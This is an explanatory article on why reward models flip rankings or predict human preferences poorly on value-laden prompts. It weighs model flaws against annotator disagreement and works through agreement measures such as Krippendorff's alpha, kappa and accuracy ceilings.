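# Reward model fragility on value-laden prompts: model flaw or label disagreement

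## Reward models, value-laden prompts and the two explanations

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer. Reward models became common with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT and many later assistants, which uses the score in place of a human reader's approval. Researchers have found that a reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses when someone rewords the prompt, and that it predicts human choices poorly when the prompt raises questions of taste, politics or morals. There are two explanations, either that the models are flawed or that the labels are at fault, because people disagree about such prompts and no model can match labels that contradict each other.

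### How developers train and use a reward model

Training a reward model starts with annotators, who each read a prompt and two responses and mark the better response. The two responses and the label form a preference pair. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, but developers usually keep only its direction, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When several people label the same pair, developers commonly keep the majority's choice and discard the rest, a practice that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examine in *Diverging Preferences*.

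The developer then takes a language model and adds a small output layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number, r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to choices. It supposes that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking A over B is A's share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e^r gives:

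P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a margin of 3 means a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer A to B and the developer trains on all ten labels. The loss is then lowest when A scores log(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than B, which reproduces the 70% split. If the developer keeps only the majority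 label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty on a question that divided people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated scores converge on the true ones, up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that each response has one true score, and that assumption is in doubt on questions of value.

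Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Researchers also use reward models to evaluate other systems. Mistakes do the most harm in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a reward model that overrates length produces a long-winded assistant.

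Some developers have since moved to generative reward models, which are language models that write out a rationale before they give a verdict. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping single-score reward models for tasks that no program can check. Instead, the model under training judges its own responses, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a generative reward model on human preference data, on the grounds that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. Lambert is less enthusiastic and notes that generative models tend to score lower on tests of reward models. They can also pick the better response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) describes a model that did so, citing the response's bullet points when the criterion was empathy. Human comparisons still shape these systems. Wu, Yasunaga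 and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found both generative and single-score models brittle under rewording.

### Value-laden prompts

A value-laden prompt is one whose best answer depends on moral, political, cultural or personal values as well as on facts. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the term in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each of ten reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, and the rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

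*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives "What is the capital of Italy?" as an example of a question where a single correct label makes sense. An annotator who prefers a response naming Milan has made an error. In contrast, a prompt from the data of Zhang and colleagues asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline and the other lists some methods. Annotators split over the pair, and they can't settle the disagreement by looking up the answer.

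A single item can also involve both facts and values. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, but any two of them agreed on which action was preferable only about 65% to 69% of the time, even with the consequences written out. Chance alone would give roughly 50%.

### Accuracy, flips and margins

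A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it scores the annotator's chosen response higher. The best reward models reach 95% or more on RewardBench, a standard test. On MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs built largely on real user requests, Zhang and colleagues measured 65% for a Skywork model that ranked third on RewardBench in January 2025. However, they counted every annotator's label, so even a model that always agreed with the majority would be marked wrong for each dissenting label. The 65% therefore includes both model errors and disagreement among annotators, and we can't tell from that figure alone how much is due to each.

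A flip is a change in which response the model ranks higher after a rewording that keeps the meaning. Wu and colleagues build their benchmark on this idea. In one of their examples, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", both responses are paraphrased too, and the ranking should stay the same. Unlike measuring accuracy, counting flips doesn't require a correct label for which response is better. If a model ranks the refusal first under one wording of the pet question and the list of methods first under an equivalent wording, both rankings can't be right, whatever one's view about animals.

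Fragility, the tendency to flip, is therefore distinct from low accuracy, but common ways of measuring it still depend on the labels. Wu and colleagues report how far accuracy drops after rewording, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts reversals only on pairs that the model originally ranked correctly. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and rewording turns ten of those wrong and eight of the others right. The model has flipped on 18 pairs, but accuracy falls by only two points and the second method records ten reversals. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests reward models that judge robots' behaviour from images, found that some models were accurate on average yet changed their verdict under equivalent instructions, while others held steady but were systematically wrong.

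Large margins on divisive pairs are a different fault. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed winners than for ties. A model with this fault can match the majority every time and never flip, but misrepresent how much annotators agree.

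### The models or the labels

The strongest evidence for a model flaw comes from cases where the labels cannot be at fault. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, across 54 variants of the "greatest thing ever" prompt and its negative counterpart. Llama-based models ranked words of individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured words of attachment, such as "love". The gap persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, and it was already visible in the underlying language models' word probabilities before any preference training. Annotator disagreement cannot explain a difference between models trained on the same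 labels. It may still have helped the difference persist, since inconsistent labels would do less to override a model's existing biases. The experiments varied the source and amount of preference data, but did not separately vary how much annotators agreed.

Reward models also show defects on prompts that don't involve values. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the answer formats of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. *RMGAP* (2026) removes the annotator's taste in another way, by using prompts written to call for the style of one particular response. The best of 24 reward models still scored only about 70%. Disagreement among annotators did not cause this shortfall, but some of it may come from prompts that failed to call for the intended style, since language models wrote them.

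The opposing case starts with how common disagreement is. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a second dataset. Such disagreement can come from annotation errors (labels given for an invalid reason, such as inattention) or from contested items, on which careful annotators hold different and defensible preferences. They judged that over 75% of the disagreements in a sample involved matters like length, complexity or a vague prompt, which points to contested items. Plank argues that evaluating a model against a single "gold" label in such cases misdescribes the model, because it marks a plausible answer as a mistake.

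The argument can be extended to flips. If opinion on a pair splits 65 to 35, a perfect predictor of the majority matches 65% of the labels. A model that has learned the split correctly gives the pair a margin of only 0.6, which a small change in the scores after rewording can reverse. Low accuracy and flips would then both follow from divided labels and ordinary imprecision in the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lends some support from outside reward modelling. Across 14 text-labelling studies, language models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with one another.

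The label-disagreement explanation is weakest in its assumption that divided labels cause flips by leading a reward model to score two responses almost equally. The models that Zhang and colleagues examined did not, on average, score divisive pairs that closely, though many individual pairs may still have margins near zero.

### Unsettled preferences and altered meanings

Both explanations assume that an annotator's label reflects a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues people gave nearly random answers when asked the same question again months later. On this view, some labels come from people who have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, and others from people who form a preference on the spot, based on what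 the wording brings to mind. In one analysis, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such unstable labels differ from real disagreement, in which each person would stand by their answer. If people's choices change with the phrasing, a model whose choices change in the same way has learned its data faithfully, so some flips look less like malfunctions.

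The remaining possibility is that the experimenter's rewording changed the question. Wu and colleagues concede that their more natural transformations, which include automatic paraphrases, do not perfectly preserve meaning. On moral questions, a small change of emphasis may matter a lot. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked 100 altered dilemmas. Both found the core conflict intact every time, but one saw unintended changes in 19% of the cases and the other in 8%, and they agreed on which cases had changed no more than expected by chance. Where a rewording did change the question, a new ranking may be the right response.

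Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Flips | The same annotator, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | Low even where annotators agree | Occur on factual and moral prompts alike, and vary between models with the same training labels | Gives the same label |
| Label disagreement | Falls as annotators divide, recovers where they agree | Cluster on divided pairs with small margins | Gives the same label on contested items, less reliably after an error |
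| No settled preference | Low even against one person's labels | Follow shifts in people's own choices under the same rewording | Often gives a different label |
| Altered meaning | Unaffected on the original wording | Vanish once only truly equivalent rewordings remain | Repeats the label for the original, may change it for the rewording |

A single flip can have more than one of these causes. Suppose that annotators split 52 to 48 and the model has learned the split exactly, which gives the preferred response a margin of 0.08. A rewording then makes the losing response slightly longer, and the model's bias towards length adds 0.2 to that response's score, reversing the ranking. The ranking would have held without the bias. It would also have held with the bias if annotators had split 90 to 10, because the margin would have been about 2.2. There is therefore no good way to say what fraction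 of the flip is due to the model. Researchers can, however, hold the labels fixed and change the model, or hold the model fixed and compare pairs on which people agree with pairs on which they disagree.

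## Measuring agreement among annotators

To compare the pairs on which people agree with the pairs on which they disagree, researchers need a measure of agreement. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, but some of that agreement comes from chance. Two people who chose between A and B by tossing coins would agree on about half of their pairs. Chance agreement is even higher when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a task in which one of two labels fits 95% of the items. Annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of the items, so 90% observed agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

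Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed it for content analysis, in which people sort newspaper articles, speeches and other texts into categories. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they disagree as much as chance would produce, and negative when they disagree more than that.

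### Working out alpha

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) starts with a table of coincidences, which counts how often two labels occur together on the same item. Each pair goes into the table twice, once in each order, because it doesn't matter which annotator gave which label.

Suppose two annotators label ten preference pairs. Both choose A on five pairs, both choose B on four, and they split on the last. The five A-A pairs add 10 to the A–A cell, the four B-B pairs add 8 to the B–B cell, and the split pair adds 1 to each of the other two cells:

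| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The annotators gave 20 labels, 11 of them A and 9 of them B. Two of the 20 coincidences are mismatches, so D_o is 0.10. D_e is the chance of getting one A and one B when drawing two of the 20 labels at random without replacement. That chance is (11/20 × 9/19) + (9/20 × 11/19), or 0.521. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.521, which is about 0.81.

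Suppose the annotators again agree on nine pairs out of ten, but this time all nine are A-A. D_o is still 0.10. The bag now holds 19 As and a single B, and the chance of drawing two different labels is (19/20 × 1/19) + (1/20 × 19/19), which is also 0.10. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.10, or 0.

The method also handles missing labels. In HelpSteer2, for example, some pairs have three annotators and others have five. An item with m labels produces m × (m − 1) coincidences, each weighted by 1/(m − 1), so every label counts equally in the total. If three annotators answer A, A and B, the six coincidences each have a weight of 1/2, which adds 1 to each of the A–A, A–B and B–A cells. An item with only one label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with.

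### Degrees of disagreement

So far every mismatch has counted equally, but annotators often grade their preferences, and a small difference in strength is less serious than a clash. Alpha allows for this by giving each combination of labels c and k a distance, d(c,k):

D_o = (1/n) × Σ o(c,k) × d(c,k)

D_e = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)

Here o(c,k) is the number of coincidences of c with k, n(c) is how often annotators used label c, n is the number of labels that can be compared with another label, and the sums run over all ordered pairs of labels.

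For nominal data (categories with no order), the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. For interval data (numbers with equal spacing), it is the squared difference. On a five-point scale from −2 for "A is much better" to 2 for "B is much better", with 0 for a tie, two annotators who both prefer A but differ on how strongly have an interval distance of 1. Slight preferences for opposite responses have a distance of 4, and strong ones have a distance of 16.

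Ordinal data have an order but no known spacing. Krippendorff calculates the distance between two ranks by counting the labels between them, adding half of the labels at each of the two ranks, and squaring the total. A rank that nobody used adds nothing to the distance. In his example, annotators used the first rank 9 times, the second 13 times and the third 10 times. The distance from first to second is (4.5 + 6.5)², or 121, and the distance from first to third is (4.5 + 13 + 5)², or about 506.

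The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people read newspaper articles about an election and rate the challenger's prospects on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 with the ordinal distance and 0.48 with the nominal one, because most disagreements were only one step apart. An alpha for graded preferences is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which distance they used.

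### Kappa statistics

Many studies of preference data report a kappa instead. Kappa statistics work with agreement, where A_o is the observed share and A_e is the share expected by chance:

kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and calculates chance from each person's own habits. If one annotator picks A 60% of the time and the other 50%, they should agree by luck on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 of the pairs, or half. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. It averages agreement over every pairing of annotators on an item and calculates chance from everyone's labels pooled together. That makes it almost the same as nominal alpha, except that it in effect returns the first label to the bag before drawing the second, which matters only in small samples. The two sets of ten pairs come out as follows:

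| Measure | 5 A-A, 4 B-B, 1 A-B | 9 A-A, 1 A-B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa differs more from Fleiss' kappa and alpha when annotators apply different standards. Suppose a strict annotator flags 70 of 100 responses as unsafe and a lenient one flags 30, all of which the strict one also flagged. They agree on 60 responses. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own flagging rate to calculate chance agreement, which gives 42 responses and a kappa of 0.31. Fleiss' kappa and alpha pool the labels, which gives chance agreement of about 50 and a coefficient of about 0.20. Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's version rewards systematic disagreement, which is itself a form of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio think the choice depends on the purpose. Alpha and Fleiss'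 kappa are suited to measuring whether other annotators would reproduce the labels. Cohen's kappa is more useful for judging how far to trust the labels on which two people agree, since a response that both a strict and a lenient judge flag is probably unsafe. The choice hardly matters with many annotators. In a study with 18, Artstein and Poesio found that it affected alpha only around the third decimal place.

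Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to graded labels by giving larger disagreements more weight. Quadratic weights, the most common choice for preference data, use the squared difference between labels and give a result close to interval alpha. Weighted kappa compares only two annotators at a time, so researchers with four annotators per item have to combine the results from different pairs of annotators.

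### Skewed labels

Artstein and Poesio defend a score of 0 for nine agreements out of ten on the grounds that reliability means being able to tell categories apart. When one label is very common, annotators can agree most of the time without paying any attention to the items, so what matters is whether they agree on the rare label. Artstein and Poesio show that when disagreements are also rare, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator matches. In the second set of ten pairs, one annotator chose B once and the other didn't match it, so there is no evidence that the two can recognise a B.

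Other researchers regard this as a defect. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing complaints since 2013 about paradoxes in chance-corrected measures, especially Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one proposed alternative for unbalanced categories, Gwet's AC1, which assumes that chance agreement becomes less common as labels become more skewed. AC1 is 0.80 on the first set of pairs, in line with the other measures, but 0.89 on the second. The two sides disagree about what to infer when nearly every label is the same. Ten pairs with a single B are too few to show whether the annotators can recognise a B, so reporting either 0 or 0.89 implies more certainty than the data allow.

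For preference pairs, alpha can also depend on the order in which the responses appear, because the labels A and B often indicate only that order. Suppose the two responses are swapped in four of the agreed pairs from the set of ten that gave an alpha of 0. Every annotator still prefers the same response, but the labels are now 5 A-A, 4 B-B and 1 A-B, and alpha is 0.81. Developers can avoid the problem by randomising the order, which produces roughly equal numbers of As and Bs. Alpha is then about twice the raw agreement, minus one.

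If A always refers to the same kind of response, such as the one that refuses, the skew is informative. The annotators may favour refusals whatever the request, and an alpha of 0 does not rule this out. The same problem affects safety labels, since most responses in ordinary use are harmless. Two annotators can agree on 95% of such labels and still have little shared understanding of what counts as harm.

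### Agreement figures for preference data

Agreement in published preference data is generally low. The last row of this table converts the raw agreement in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, assuming both options were about equally popular.

| Data | What annotators judged | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Which response is better, and whether slightly or significantly | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
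| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, converted into a preference | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless pairs | Which response is of higher quality, and by how much | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.43, alpha 0.44 |
| Dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs* | Which action is preferable | 3 | About 0.30 to 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues report the first two figures. The third comes from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), in which 33 computer science graduate students labeled 720 pairs, half from Anthropic's helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. When Dsouza and Kovatchev considered only the direction of each preference, not its strength, both measures fell to 0.40.

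HelpSteer2's agreement figure is higher than MultiPref's, possibly because its annotators scored each response separately instead of choosing between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. The same students did both tasks, and weighted kappa was 0.38 for the preferences implied by their separate ratings and 0.40 for their direct choices. The difference between the two datasets may therefore have more to do with their prompts, annotators or instructions.

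Agreement figures also depend on which items researchers leave out. HelpSteer2's developers removed pairs with high disagreement from the version they first released, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that discarding the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing items because annotators disagreed about them is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate or that the discarded ones were mistakes. On value-laden prompts, this kind of filtering may remove the pairs that people disagree about because their values differ.

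Researchers can also disagree about what causes annotators' disagreements. Three members of Zhang's team independently identified the causes of disagreement in 50 pairs from each dataset. Because a pair could have several causes, they measured their agreement with a version of alpha that uses the distance between sets of labels. Alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, so their finding that most disagreements come from matters such as length and complexity depends partly on their own judgment.

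### The 0.80 and 0.667 thresholds

Krippendorff proposed the best-known standards for alpha in 1980. A value above 0.80 indicates good reliability, and a value between 0.667 and 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, he proposed the lower limit very cautiously, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is fair on that scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standards.

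The thresholds apply to the true value of alpha, which a sample only estimates. Hayes and Krippendorff repeatedly resampled the judgments in their newspaper example and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. There was a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80, but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. They consider it irrelevant to test whether agreement is better than chance, because data can pass that test and still be far too unreliable to use.

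These standards were meant for research that uses labels to measure text. If one team of coders finds that a newspaper became more hostile to a politician, another team with the same instructions should find the same. When it doesn't, either some coders are wrong or the categories don't suit the material. On this view, high agreement is necessary but doesn't prove that the labels are right, since coders can share a prejudice.

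Other researchers question whether this reasoning carries over to subjective tasks. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, share Plank's objection to a single correct label. On questions such as whether language is offensive, such a label puts one person's interpretation above the others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that reliability and validity can conflict. Coders can easily reproduce a keyword count, but it may miss the concept the researchers care about. Similarly, annotators told to prefer the shorter response would achieve an alpha close to 1, but their labels would not show which response people like.

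Low agreement can nevertheless be a sign of poor instructions. The same study found that clarifying a vague set of coding rules substantially increased agreement among people, and between people and language models. But clearer instructions don't always help. Uma and colleagues describe a project in which annotators labelled words by part of speech, and more detailed guidelines failed to remove the hard cases. If some disagreement persists even there, better guidelines are unlikely to remove it on ethical questions such as how to discipline a pet.

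Alpha is also a poor guide to whether a model can learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio discuss simulations in which models learned well from unreliable labels when the disagreements were random, since random errors tend to cancel out. When the disagreements followed a pattern, models learned the pattern too and did worse, even though the labels were more reliable. Artstein and Poesio accept the result but reply that agreement studies are meant to establish whether the labels capture anything real.

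The thresholds make sense when annotators are supposed to be measuring the same thing. A developer checking whether responses comply with a written policy on dangerous content has good reason to worry about an alpha of 0.40. A developer who wants to know what people prefer is more like a pollster. Disagreement among respondents doesn't invalidate an election poll, but the pollster does need to know that another sample would divide in about the same way. Many preference datasets mix the two purposes by asking annotators both to follow guidelines on quality and to say which response they like.

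### What a single coefficient hides

Alpha doesn't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from convictions. Suppose all annotators would prefer the same response to each prompt if they were careful, but each independently slips on 18% of pairs. If A and B are preferred equally often, any two annotators agree about 70% of the time and alpha is about 0.40. Now suppose nobody slips, everyone agrees on 40% of pairs, and annotators are evenly divided on the other 60%. Alpha is again 0.40. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, explicitly says that the measure of agreement between coders combines each coder's own inconsistency with differences between coders. Researchers have to collect repeat ratings from the same people to separate the two.

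A coefficient for a whole dataset can also stay the same when annotators disagree on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement whether students chose between responses or rated them singly, but the items with wide disagreement were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. The evidence is fairly weak, because each item had only two annotators, and a careless answer from either could make an item look ambiguous in one format and clear in the other.

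In a chapter on annotation, Artstein warns that an overall agreement coefficient can conceal variation between items, labels and annotators. Marston and colleagues found an example when they tested how well 46 language models could categorise 150 synthetic interview transcripts, written with an AI model to resemble refugees' accounts of their needs. They ranked the models by alpha, then examined the best ones more closely. Even those differed in how well they recognised discrimination and needs that the transcripts expressed indirectly.

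Another thing that alpha conceals is whether opinion is scattered or split into two camps. Suppose twelve annotators use the five-point preference scale on two pairs:

| Pair | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Most annotators see little difference in the first pair, while in the second they all have a preference and are evenly divided. The average is a tie for both pairs and the spread around it is the same, so the pairs contribute equally to the observed disagreement when researchers use the interval distance.

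*Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) proposes a measure that separates these cases, the normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU). It starts at the tallest bar in the histogram of ratings and moves outwards in both directions, comparing each bar with the one before it. If opinion has a single peak, the bars never rise, so any rise indicates a second peak. nDFU is the largest rise divided by the height of the tallest bar. For the first pair there is no rise, so nDFU is 0. For the second, the bars go from 6 to 0 and back up to 6, so nDFU is 6/6, or 1.

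They tested the measure on 15 charts of opinion that 60 researchers had rated for polarisation, and it had a correlation of 0.90 with the average rating. In a test set of about 10,000 comments from news sites, about a third had an nDFU above zero. They also suggest that the measure works with ten or fewer labels per item, but the experiment they cite varied the number of experts who judged the charts, not the number of labels in each chart. Preference datasets rarely have more than five labels per pair, and with so few, a second peak can easily appear by chance. If one annotator answers "A slightly better" and two answer "B slightly better", nDFU is 0.5.

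When annotators split into two camps, the camps sometimes correspond to different groups of people. Pavlopoulos and Likas suggest dividing the annotators by a characteristic such as gender or race and recalculating nDFU for each group. If nDFU is above zero for all annotators together but zero within each group, the characteristic may explain the split. One comment that met this test described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. LGBTQ annotators considered the comment toxic and a control group did not. But when an item has only a handful of annotators, dividing them by any characteristic tends to remove second peaks, and a group with one annotator always has an nDFU of zero. A fairer test would check whether the real groups explain more of the splits than randomly formed groups do.

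### Second pools and averaged labels

If annotators from one group agree with one another, alpha will be high even if everyone else would have answered differently. Cross-replication reliability addresses this by having a second pool of annotators label the same items. It has the same form as alpha, but compares each label from one pool only with labels from the other. Expected disagreement is how often labels from the two pools would differ if researchers paired them without regard to item.

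A low agreement score between two pools of annotators may mean that the pools hold different views, or only that annotators within each pool often disagree. To correct for disagreement within the pools, researchers divide the score by the square root of the product of the two pools' alphas. Suppose annotators in two countries label responses as safe or unsafe, using each label equally often, and alpha is 0.40 within each country. If the score between countries is also 0.40, the ratio is 1, and annotators agree with people in the other country as much as with people in their own. If the score is 0.20, the ratio is 0.5, and the two countries differ about which responses are unsafe. A reward model trained on one country's labels and tested on the other's would then look less accurate because of this difference, which neither country's alpha measures.

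A ratio of 1 shows that the pattern of disagreement is reproducible, which is what a pollster would want to know. It doesn't prove that the disagreements within each country are reasonable, because a confusing instruction could cause the same mistakes in both places.

Averaging offers another way to get reproducible results from people who disagree. Hayes and Krippendorff note that the reliability of an average is a different quantity from agreement between individuals. If single labels have an alpha of a, the average of k labels has a reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

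reliability of average = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

The reliability of an average of k labels is the correlation to expect between the averages from two separate panels of k people. If we treat weighted kappa as an approximation to interval alpha, reliability is about 0.59 for the average of MultiPref's four labels, and for HelpSteer2 it is about 0.66 with three annotators and 0.76 with five. To reach 0.80, MultiPref would need about 11 annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 about seven.

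Developers who keep only the majority's choice lose some of this benefit, because a small change in the average can reverse the majority. If 55% of people prefer one response, most members of a five-person panel will choose the other about 41% of the time. A panel of a thousand would almost always identify the more popular response, but 45% of people would still prefer the other one, which limits how accurately any model can predict an individual's choice.

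## What label disagreement could explain in theory

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach against a given set of imperfect or divided labels. If a test uses one person's label for each pair, a model can do no better than choose the response that most people would prefer, so the ceiling is the average size of the majority. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same rule for emotion labels. Researchers seldom know how large the majority is on each pair. They usually estimate it from an agreement figure, and the estimate depends on what they assume about why people disagreed.

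### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that any two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, about as often as annotators agreed on the preferable action in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. Assume that one response in every pair is truly better, and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability, q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.65

The solution is q = (1 + √(2 × 0.65 − 1)) / 2, or 0.774, so each annotator gives the correct label 77.4% of the time. A model that always predicted the correct label would therefore match a single annotator's label 77.4% of the time. This is higher than the 65% agreement between annotators because either annotator in a pair can be wrong, while the model makes no mistakes.

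Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. Everyone prefers the same response on 30% of pairs, and people are evenly divided on the other 70%. Two annotators agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so they again agree on 65% of pairs. But a model can match only half the labels on the divided pairs, whatever it predicts, so the ceiling is now 65%.

An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine the ceiling. These two populations are the extremes. If a share p of people prefer the more popular response, agreement on that pair is p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p. The ceiling therefore can't be lower than the agreement rate, and for a given agreement rate it is highest when p is the same for every pair. With 65% agreement, a reward model that is 66% accurate could be almost at the ceiling or 11 points below it.

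| | Equal error rate on every pair | 30% unanimous, 70% evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 65% | 65% |
| Three annotators all agree | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Four annotators all agree | 36.1% | 38.8% |
| Ceiling against one label | 77.4% | 65% |
| Ceiling against the majority of three | 87.0% | 65% |
| Ceiling against the majority of five | 92.0% | 65% |

Adding a third annotator doesn't help to tell the populations apart, because with two options the rate at which three people all agree can be calculated from the rate for two. A fourth helps only slightly. Replacing single labels with majority labels separates the populations much more clearly. Majorities cancel out mistakes, which raises the ceiling, but they can't settle a question on which people are evenly divided.

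A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although many researchers treat inter-annotator agreement as the most a model can achieve. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows this with simulated annotators who leaned towards the right answer but often missed it. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them on new items at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model could still exceed the annotators' agreement with each other when they had different thresholds, provided it had most of the information they were using.

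The same holds for graded scores. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that a perfect model's correlation with the average of several ratings is the square root of that average's reliability. On a set of essays by learners of English, the average weighted kappa between two raters was 0.50, but the ceiling was 0.82. A standard language model scored 0.54, which is above the raters' agreement but well below the ceiling. Uto defines the "true" score as the average over all possible raters, so the method works even when raters sincerely disagree. But the ceiling applies only to predicting that average, and it is too high if the raters share a bias.

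### Leave-one-out and split-half ceilings

With several labels per item, researchers can measure how well annotators predict one another's labels. For a leave-one-out ceiling, they set aside one annotator's label and check whether it matches the majority of the others. For a split-half ceiling, they randomly divide the annotators into two groups and check how often the two majorities agree. Both methods require keeping an annotator's own vote out of the majority it is compared with.

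In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. They report a leave-one-out ceiling of 0.741, calculated by dividing the size of the majority by five. They describe this as one designer's accuracy against the other four, but the calculation includes the designer's own vote, and five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on average.

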